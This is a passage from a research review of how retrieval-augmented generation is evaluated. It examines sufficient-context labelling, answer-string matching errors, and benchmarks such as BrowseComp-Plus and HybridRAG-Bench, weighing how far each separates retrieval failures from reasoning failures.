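On the same kind of text, however, reader models also failed when retrieval could not have been the cause. GLM-5.2 missed 12 of 16 two-step questions even though it was given the entire text. In another test, four models received the same retrieved lines in two different orders, with every needed line included. Using the reranker's order improved accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons and lowered it in two. Each comparison covers only eight questions, but the pattern suggests that reader models often fail to use evidence they already have.

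The conclusion about retrieval is therefore reasonable for the news questions but too broad for NoLiMa, where much of the reasoning happens during the search. A separate retriever, or a reader searching a long text itself, has to connect Brandade with fish and fish with a vegan's diet before it can pick out the right line.

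## The sufficient-context study: is the retrieved text enough to answer?

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, either the retrieved text lacked the evidence or the model failed to use it. To tell which, we need to know whether the text was enough to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined this property, used a language model to label it, and compared how models behave with and without sufficient context.

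### A definition that needs no reference answer

A question and its text have sufficient context if some plausible answer to the question follows from the text. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two members of the team, give the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A text that puts the room at CERN is sufficient, while one explaining that a 404 error can come from a typing mistake or a deleted page is relevant but insufficient.

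Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can check its evidence before it replies. "Plausible" only means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. A text that wrongly put the room at another laboratory would also be sufficient.

This is the main difference from entailment, which requires the text to support a given answer. Suppose two people share a name, and the reference answer is about one while the text describes the other. The text doesn't entail the reference answer, but it is sufficient because a reader can answer the question from it.

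Joren and colleagues count a text as sufficient if the reader can answer by combining facts in it, but not if the reader has to supply a missing connection. If the question is where Bob was born, a text that says only that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The answer-string rule would accept both versions because both contain "New York".

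Another of their examples is more lenient. Ali lives in Paris, which could be in France or Texas, and the question asks for his country. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, because no train runs from Texas to France, which the reader has to know already. The definition rules out only "specialized knowledge" and doesn't set a clear limit on what knowledge a reader may use.

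### How often the answer-string rule is right

Human experts judged whether the text given with each of 115 questions was sufficient to answer it, without using the reference answers. The questions came from four benchmarks, including Natural Questions, and the team deliberately made them hard, for example by adding closely related text that did not settle the answer. The team then tested how well several automatic methods reproduced the experts' labels. In the table, precision is the share of texts a method labelled sufficient that were sufficient according to the experts, and recall is the share of sufficient texts the method found.

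| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown one worked example | No | 93.0% | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained for grading | No | 87.8% | 0.853 | 0.935 |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 0.938 | 0.726 |
| Search for the answer's words | Yes | 80.9% | 0.870 | 0.758 |

The last row works out to 54 texts that contained the answer's words and 61 that did not. Of the 54, 7 were insufficient, and of the 61, 15 were sufficient. So treating a failed string search as missing evidence was wrong about a quarter of the time.

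Some of those 15 may not matter for scoring a retriever. Under the definition, a text can count as sufficient even if it supports a different answer from the reference, but a retriever should get credit only for text that supports the right answer. The sample is also small, so the 80.9% could be about seven points too high or too low.

Mo and colleagues came closest to repeating this comparison, using MuSiQue. String matching agreed with their model judge 80.8% of the time, almost the same rate, but the errors were mostly in the opposite direction. Their figures imply that about a quarter of the matches were false, while string matching missed only about 9% of the answerable steps. One likely reason is that they searched everything the system had retrieved up to that step, which gives more chances for an accidental match. In an earlier check of 20 questions from Natural Questions, *Evidentiality-guided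 Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) also found that passages containing the answer's words gave no evidence for the answer in 30% of cases.

Every Hit@k score based on the rule therefore contains errors in both directions, and they don't reliably cancel. On the 115 cases, the rule counted 47% of the texts as sufficient when 54% were. On MuSiQue, it overstated the share by more than ten points. Comparing one retriever's scores across benchmarks is therefore risky. Comparing two retrievers on the same benchmark is safer, though the rule's errors could produce a lead of two or three points. They are unlikely to explain DPR's 19-point lead over BM25 on Natural Questions.

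### More than half of MuSiQue

Joren and colleagues then had Gemini label three datasets. Gemini labeled the text sufficient for 77.4% of 452 questions from FreshQA, which contains questions about changing facts and lists web pages that should support the answers. On samples of 500 questions each, the figure was about 44% for HotpotQA and 44.6% for MuSiQue.

HotpotQA's low figure may be due to poor retrieval, since the text was the top five results of a search. Poor retrieval can't explain MuSiQue's figure, because Trivedi and colleagues supplied each question with paragraphs that contain the answer to every step. Cutting the text short didn't explain it either, because raising the limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made practically no difference.

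Part of the explanation is that an answer can stand in a paragraph without the fact that makes it the answer. Even when a step's gold paragraph was among the retrieved text, the judge used by Mo and colleagues called the step unanswerable 18.3% of the time. If steps fail independently at that rate, the share of questions with at least one failed step is:

- two steps: 1 − 0.817² = 33%
- three steps: 1 − 0.817³ = 45%
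- four steps: 1 − 0.817⁴ = 55%

With MuSiQue's mix of lengths, that comes to about 41% of questions. *ConRAG* found an unsupported link in only 15% of questions.

The rest may be Gemini's mistakes. None of the 115 test cases came from MuSiQue, so the 93% accuracy may not hold for MuSiQue's chains of up to four steps. Such judges can also be biased towards "insufficient". The one in *S2G-RAG* (2026), tested on HotpotQA, rejected 31.6% of adequate evidence but accepted only 6.4% of inadequate evidence. MuSiQue's evidence clearly has gaps, but 55.4% is probably too high, and a figure between 15% and 41% fits the other counts better.

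### Right answers from insufficient text

The next table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, grouped by whether Gemini had labelled the retrieved text sufficient or insufficient. A language model, given a separate prompt, judged whether each answer was correct.

| Reader | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
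|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 | 41.2 | 83.4 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 44.1 | 83.4 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 | 33.3 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 10.1 | 64.1 | 37.9 |

The three stronger models did well with sufficient text. When the text was insufficient, they were still right 35% to 62% of the time, according to the paper (the lowest figure in its table is 33.3%). Scores on these benchmarks therefore include many right answers that the text, by this measure, did not justify.

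The human labels give a much lower figure. On the 52 cases that people judged insufficient, Gemini and Claude were right 9.6% of the time and GPT-4o 23.1%. Those questions may simply have been harder to guess or remember. But labelling errors could also account for a good part of the difference. Suppose Gemini gets 83.4% of MuSiQue questions right when the text is truly sufficient and 9.6% when it isn't. To reach 49.5%, the "insufficient" group would have to contain about 54% mislabelled questions:

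0.54 × 83.4 + 0.46 × 9.6 ≈ 49.5

Even with that many errors, about a quarter of MuSiQue would still have truly insufficient text, which is within the range above. This is only a rough check because it assumes that the two sets of questions are equally easy.

A cleaner test uses text that lacks evidence by design. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) tested four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the paired questions from MuSiQue's stricter version, with and without the evidence for one step. Without that evidence, each model still gave the same correct answer to between 18.3% and 22.4% of the questions it answered correctly with the full evidence. The equivalent figure was about 73% for the three much stronger models that Tao and colleagues tested in 2026. The two studies removed evidence in somewhat different ways, but the large gap is consistent with stronger models filling in the missing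 step from stored knowledge.

When the stronger models weren't right, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. When human labellers had judged the text insufficient, Gemini was wrong 40.4% of the time and GPT-4o 15.4%. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no text to 66.1% with insufficient text. The 10.2% covers all the questions and the 66.1% only those labelled insufficient, which are probably harder, so the text caused only part of that rise. Newer models did not clearly fix the problem. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered texts so that a model should refuse to answer, and tested more than 30 models. Even leading models refused correctly less than half the time when the evidence spanned several documents, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning helped.

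A system that refused whenever its retrieved text was insufficient would also lose some correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, which raised accuracy on the questions the model answered by up to 10%. The label did not help Gemma on MuSiQue. Google has since built a sufficiency check into a commercial RAG system, which Google Research describes in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*.

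### Guessing, remembering and filling gaps

Joren and colleagues read through the correct answers that models gave when the retrieved text was insufficient, and sorted them into eight types. Some were guesses on questions that give a model an even chance, such as yes/no questions or one about which of two bands has more members. Others came from stored knowledge alone, from guessing what an ambiguous question meant, or from mistakes by the model that labelled the text or graded the answer.

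The remaining three types combine the text with something else:

- One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text says that this is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse. The reader has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.
- Another asks which role an actress in *Claudine's Return* played on a television comedy. The text lists the actresses but not their roles, so the reader has to remember the role.
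- A third asks how many cyclists have won all three of the women's Grand Tour equivalents in one year. The reader has to cross-check lists of events and winners, year by year.

The cycling question seems to be mislabeled as having insufficient context. If the lists hold the necessary facts, the text is sufficient by the paper's definition, however long the deduction takes. A model that answers correctly has then reasoned from complete evidence, though the label implies that the evidence was incomplete.

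The paper attributes most of the correct answers to stored knowledge. GPT-4o's results fit that, since it correctly answered 48.0% of all HotpotQA questions with no text and 59.5% of the "insufficient" ones with the retrieved text. But the paper reports that many correct answers remain after removing questions the model can answer without text, so the text must often have helped. It doesn't count the answers of each type, so it is unclear how many of them involved inference.

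### When one study's insufficient text is another's evidence

Part of the disagreement is about what a reader may bring to a text. Mozafari and colleagues define inferential question answering as combining clues, background knowledge and logic. The text about Mickey Mouse could easily count as answer-supporting in QUIT, since its labels depend only on whether a small model answers correctly, but the text is insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition because a connection is missing.

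Most of QUIT would probably fail the stricter definition of sufficient context. Its clues about France never mention Édouard Daladier, so they don't establish which country he led. QUIT would count the answer "France" as successful inference, while the sufficient-context study would count it as correct without enough evidence. DROP's painting question has sufficient context under either view because the text gives both prices and the reader only has to subtract, even though the answer itself doesn't appear in the text.

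NoLiMa is a borderline case because knowing where the Semper Opera House is may count as specialized knowledge or as common knowledge, like knowing that no train runs from Texas to France.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) argues that sufficiency is a property of the question and the passages, not of the model that reads them. This is practical because the label stays the same when a better model comes along. QUIT's labels change with the reader, and they can also count a lucky guess as evidence that a passage is relevant. If Bob was born in New York and a model guesses this from his mother's birthplace, the passage about his mother would be labeled "fully relevant". But a label based only on the text can't give credit for using outside knowledge well, which is much of what people do when they read. The stricter definition is better for deciding whether a system's answer is safe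 to trust, but it is too strict for measuring inference unless researchers also record which outside facts an answer needs.

### Text that narrows the answer down

Researchers have also recently questioned whether two labels are enough. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a benchmark by Zhang and Wu with five levels of evidence, including partial support that still lets a reader infer the answer. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, study a narrower case, in which the text names only the category the answer belongs to. For example, the answer to "Which disease does lovastatin treat?" might be "familial hyperlipidemia" when the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia.

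They wrote multiple-choice questions with five diseases and a sixth option for "not enough information". In the main comparison, all four wrong diseases were close relatives of the right one. Qwen2.5 7B gave these results:

| What the passage names | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact disease | 71.7% | 3.8% | 24.5% |
| Only its family | 26.5% | 18.1% | 55.3% |
| Neither | 13.8% | 2.5% | 83.8% |

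The model answered far more often when the passage named the disease's family, and many of the extra answers were wrong. The rows cover different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited 130 passages that named the exact disease. Replacing that name with the family's name made models decline 17.4 points less often than deleting the sentence did. This is good evidence that the family name itself made them more likely to answer.

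The correct answers in the middle row are weak evidence of inference, because many of the wrong options belonged to the same disease family as the correct one and the passage could not rule them out. When the researchers removed the options from 120 questions and asked for free-text answers, no model named the exact disease from a passage that gave only its family. The models date from 2024 and had at most 14 billion parameters, so a newer model might recall what lovastatin treats, but it would be relying on memory for what the passage leaves out.

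## Tests that separate finding evidence from reasoning over it

Joren and colleagues judged whether the text a model received contained enough information to answer the question. Researchers can also choose the evidence in advance. They ask a model the same questions several times, changing only the text it receives, and compare the scores.

### Theory papers with the answer left out

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of this kind from theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025. Doctoral students each took a paper in their own field, turned its main result into a question with a short answer, and listed the concepts needed to derive it, such as theorems and formulas. Starting from the paper's reference list, they collected documents that explain these concepts and added distractors on the same topic. Questions come with an average of 6.5 documents,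 none of which may state the answer, even in an equivalent form.

Each model answers every question under four conditions. The averages below cover fourteen models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

| What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The question | 55.9 |
| The question and the list of concepts | 75.4 |
| The question and the relevant documents | 62.9 |
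| The question, the relevant documents and the distractors | 51.2 |

Replacing the list of concepts with documents lowered scores by 12.5 points, and adding distractors lowered them by another 11.7. The effect of distractors varied by model. GPT-5.2, the best model, lost only 0.3 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 14.6.

The students tried each question on a model without internet access, such as DeepSeek-R1, to exclude questions that models could answer from memory. They kept a question only if the model failed all three attempts without the concepts and had at least one success and one failure when given them.

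After such a filter, an average of 55.9 with no evidence is surprisingly high. Some of the tested models may be able to answer more questions from memory than the ones used for filtering. The scoring probably matters more, because a language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 and could give 0.5 to an answer with the core idea but noticeable errors. A model could therefore fail every attempt in the filter and still earn half marks in the test. This means 55.9 is not the share of questions that models can answer from memory. Still, the test has no condition in which a model can answer nothing without evidence, as was nearly the case for the small models in QUIT.

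The filter also affects the score when the concepts are provided, because the students rewrote or dropped questions that the filtering model always answered correctly with them. Some of the 25 points still missing in that condition therefore come from how the students chose the questions.

### A black hole with a missing assumption

One question is about bumblebee gravity, a theory that adds an extra field to general relativity. It asks for A(r), a function that describes how gravity slows clocks at distance r from a black hole, when there is also an "external coupled matter field". The list of concepts supplies most of what a solver needs:

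- The matter field is electromagnetic, with potential φ = q/r, where q is the charge.
- A second function, S(r), describes how space stretches near the black hole, and S = (1 + ℓ)/A. Here ℓ measures the effect of the bumblebee field.
- The functions obey this equation, in which a prime marks a derivative with respect to r:

A′S′/(4AS) − A″/(2A) + A′²/(4A²) + S′/(rS) + 2φ′²S/(2 + ℓ) = 0

Putting (1 + ℓ)/A in place of S makes the first and third terms cancel. With φ′² = q²/r⁴, the rest simplifies to:

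A″ + 2A′/r = 4(1 + ℓ)q² / ((2 + ℓ)r⁴)

Integrating twice, with A approaching 1 far from a black hole of mass M, gives the reference answer:

A = 1 − 2M/r + 2(1 + ℓ)q² / ((2 + ℓ)r²)

When Gemini 3 Pro had all the documents, it answered 1 − 2M/r, the solution for empty space, which it took from one of them. Ying and colleagues attribute the error to ignoring the matter field. The model did ignore it, but the field is identified as electromagnetic only in the list of concepts, not in the question. In this case, the list therefore supplies information missing from the question as well as reducing how much the model has to read. It also includes the right equation, which the model would otherwise have to choose as part of the reasoning.

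Ying and colleagues call the whole 24-point drop between the concepts and the full set of documents "retrieval loss". The black hole question suggests that reasoning failures and missing information also contribute to the drop. Their software could cut the middle out of any text longer than 30,000 characters, and Gemini's reasoning mentioned that the derivation it was looking for was missing. Models also had to open the documents one at a time, so they could answer before reading them all.

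Failures are easier to interpret when the model is given the concepts. In one such case, DeepSeek-V3.1 had to count the equations in a system from Schubert calculus, a branch of geometry. The concepts described how to construct the system, but the model instead took three rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 4 and counted how often a number is followed by a smaller one. It got 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, while the reference answer is 7. Since the model already had the concepts, a failed search can't explain this error.

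### Worse with documents than without

Twelve of the fourteen models scored lower with the full set of documents than with none. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 64.2 to 53.7. All fourteen scored higher with only the relevant documents than with none, so the distractors must account for much of the drop.

Ying and colleagues suggest that a model given documents may drop a workable line of reasoning based on its own knowledge and then fail to build another from the text. That is plausible, but the instructions also differed. Only the models with documents were told not to guess, and a good guess could earn partial credit.

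A language model also classified wrong answers from five of the models, in samples meant to contain 50 answers each. With the full set of documents, an average of about 40 answers per sample lacked a core concept and about 40 contained a reasoning error. Misused concepts (7) and errors of calculation or notation (4) were much rarer. If 40 of 50 answers have one fault and 40 have another, at least 30 have both. The labels therefore can't separate the two causes well, since a model that lacks the right theorem will usually reason badly too.

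When the concepts were supplied, the counts for missing concepts and faulty reasoning each fell to about 9. But the labels in that condition total only about 22, so the samples must have been smaller. The differences between the four conditions are better evidence than these labels.

### BrowseComp-Plus: a fixed collection for search agents

The sandbox provides a handful of documents, so it doesn't test searching a large collection. OpenAI's BrowseComp does, with 1,266 questions about obscure facts that agents answer by searching the live web. But the web changes, and the benchmark's answers may appear on it.

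In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to guess how much confidence climate scientists had placed in statements from published UN reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it. Lacombe and colleagues suggest that access to information may matter more than reasoning. But the reports print the confidence level right after each statement, so the search may have just found the answer.

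In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it look for web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then checked the pages, leaving 830 questions. To find distractors, the researchers broke each question into simpler searches and collected the results.

One question asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. One document is the publication, and two others describe its authors.

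The students labeled the documents that hold the final answer separately from the other evidence. Questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 2.9 documents that hold the answer. Chen and colleagues call only the latter "gold documents", which is narrower than the usual meaning. A gold document doesn't have to contain the answer string. If the answer is that an author has written seven publications, a web page listing all seven counts as gold even if the number 7 is not on it. The reader has to count the publications to get the answer, so the label covers some inferential evidence as well as pages with an answer to copy.

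### From no search to all the evidence

In a later version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a condition without search. The table shows the percentage of questions that four models answered correctly. BM25 is the weak retriever and Qwen3-Embedding-8B is the strong one.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | not tested |
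| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |

GPT-4.1 scored 58 points higher when it was given the evidence than when it searched for it with the strong retriever, so most of its errors as an agent came from failing to find the evidence. People checked the 6.5% of questions it still got wrong and found that the documents were sufficient to answer them, so those errors came from how the model used the documents. For Qwen3-32B, 50 of the remaining errors occurred because the documents were too long to fit in the model's input.

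The better retriever mattered much more here than in BRIGHT-Pro, where agents that could keep searching did about equally well with a weak one. Memory probably helps less here, since few models can produce the title of an obscure publication on bread from memory. GPT-5 and o3 are partial exceptions, and Chen and colleagues suspect both may have been trained on BrowseComp.

A score of 93.5% with all the evidence does not show that GPT-4.1 can reason through these questions, because the supplied documents include no distractors and nearly half of them contain the answer. For the bread question, a model could ignore the clues about the authors and return the title of the only publication in the documents, much as a reader of HotpotQA could pick the only animal. The labels would allow a harder test that mixes the gold documents with the question's own distractors, about 76 on average. If the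 model's accuracy stayed high, it would more likely be checking the clues.

Finding evidence also takes some reasoning, because an agent has to decide what to look for. With the strong retriever, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question, while Qwen3-32B made fewer than one even though its instructions told it to use the tool. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its searches rose from about 2 to 18 and its accuracy from 24.9% to 42.9%. Fixing the collection makes retrievers comparable, but an agent may still fail to find a document because it reasoned poorly.

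### Found, but perhaps not seen

Newer models do better. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reported 69.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same strong retriever. When the model instead searched the files directly, using ordinary commands for finding words and opening documents, it reached 80.0%. The agent software also differed, so the search method may not explain the whole gain.

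Li and colleagues looked at 176 questions that the direct search got right and the retriever-based agent got wrong. The retriever had returned none of the gold documents for 34 of these questions, some of them for 83, and all of them for 59. Li and colleagues conclude that the failures came mostly from poor use of documents already found.

In the standard setup, an agent sees only the first 512 tokens of each document, so for some questions it can retrieve every gold document without seeing the answer. Chen and colleagues found that at least one gold document has the answer within those tokens for 86.5% of questions. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

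Direct search also becomes less accurate as the collection grows. On a sample of 100 questions, its accuracy fell by 13.6 points when the collection doubled to 200,000 documents, and it fell to 37.5% at 400,000 documents.

In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (November 2026) tested three agent models, including GPT-5.4, on BrowseComp-Plus and two successors. The largest collection had 553 million documents but only 57 questions. Their search tool returns a short extract from each matching passage and lets the agent request more of the surrounding text. Every model was more accurate with this tool than with two earlier ones. So accuracy can depend on which parts of a document an agent sees, as well as on which documents it finds.

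Small models remain far behind. *CAFE* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model specifically to search, and the model reached an exact-match score of only 7.7% on BrowseComp-Plus.

### HybridRAG-Bench: what retrieval adds to the model alone

*How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HybridRAG-Bench, a benchmark that compares models with and without retrieval on recent research papers about artificial intelligence, public policy and bioinformatics. Models should be less able to answer questions about recent papers from memory. On an older set of questions about films, scores without retrieval rose from 24% to 34% to 44% across three successive Qwen models, largely because the newer models had learned more recent facts.

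A program extracts facts from the papers and links them into a network called a knowledge graph. It then picks a chain of linked facts, and a language model writes a question about the chain. Another check removes questions that need outside knowledge or "unsupported inference". The remaining questions can still require several steps of reasoning, as long as the evidence supports each step. But the check excludes most questions like QUIT's, in which the reader has to supply a missing connection.

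The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-72B and two Llama models. The table gives Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on the papers about artificial intelligence. When tested alone, the model reasoned step by step. EvoReasoner uses both the text and the knowledge graph.

| Question type | Model alone | With retrieved text | EvoReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 25.2 | 53.6 | 71.8 |
| One fact with a condition | 29.4 | 67.6 | 75.5 |
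| Several facts | 25.9 | 41.8 | 65.9 |
| Several facts, difficult | 23.8 | 29.3 | 53.5 |
| Counterfactual | 87.0 | 48.5 | 88.3 |
| Open-ended | 50.6 | 85.1 | 90.8 |

Retrieved text added 28 points on questions about one fact but fewer than 6 on the difficult questions about several facts. The retriever may have missed some of the facts, or the model may have failed to combine them. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because no condition gave the model exactly the right passages.

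The counterfactual questions change one detail, such as the method or dataset, and ask how the conclusion would differ. The model did far better on these questions with no evidence, so they don't require reading the papers. Lin and colleagues take this result as a sign that the questions test reasoning more than retrieval. But the reference answers are deliberately cautious, so a sensible general reply may be enough to match them.

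Counterfactual questions also distort the average. They are only 13% of this set but account for about a third of the model's correct answers without retrieval. Retrieval raises accuracy by 15 points, from 35% to 50%, when they are included, and by 23 points when they are excluded.

EvoReasoner's lead also calls for caution, because the questions follow chains in the same graph that it searches, so part of the route to each answer is already in a form it can use. HybridRAG-Bench can measure how much a whole system improves on a model alone, but not how much of that improvement comes from reasoning, although the paper's title raises that question.

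### A world the model has never read about

Using invented facts gives the strongest protection against a model answering from memory. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) used three German books about the fictional world of The Dark Eye, a tabletop role-playing game. The study examined whether a model should reason in the language of the documents, and also tested the model with reasoning switched off.

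The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, searched the books itself. Without the books, its answers averaged 1.34 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those of a much larger Qwen model averaged 1.32. The few correct answers were about things that are also true in the real world, such as how mangroves take root. Nearly all the points scored above this baseline therefore depended on the books.

The main results compare reasoning switched off with ordinary reasoning, in whatever language the model chose:

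| Questions | Reasoning off | Ordinary reasoning | Who rated the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 585 answerable from one passage | 3.90 | 3.72 | A language model |
| 30 needing several passages | 2.78 | 3.01 | Three human experts |

Switching reasoning off gave the highest score of any setting on single-passage questions, but tied for the lowest among the settings with retrieval on multi-hop questions. Hauck and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when a question is complex enough and otherwise mostly adds noise.

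The evidence is weak for both kinds of question. The language model that rated the single-passage answers tended to give higher marks to short ones, and answers were shortest with reasoning off. In a check of 50 answers, it sometimes gave the lowest mark to an answer that a person rated 3 or 4. Hauck and colleagues think this bias explains part of the advantage of answering with reasoning off. On the multi-hop questions, all three experts preferred the answers with ordinary reasoning, but the average difference was only 0.23 points over 30 questions.

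The evidence was not fixed either, because the model wrote its own searches and could read different passages with reasoning on than with it off. When the researchers forced it to reason in French, it sometimes searched the German books in French. It would be cleaner to save the passages from one set of searches and give them to the model in both modes. Human raters could then judge whether reasoning improved the answers or only changed what the model found.
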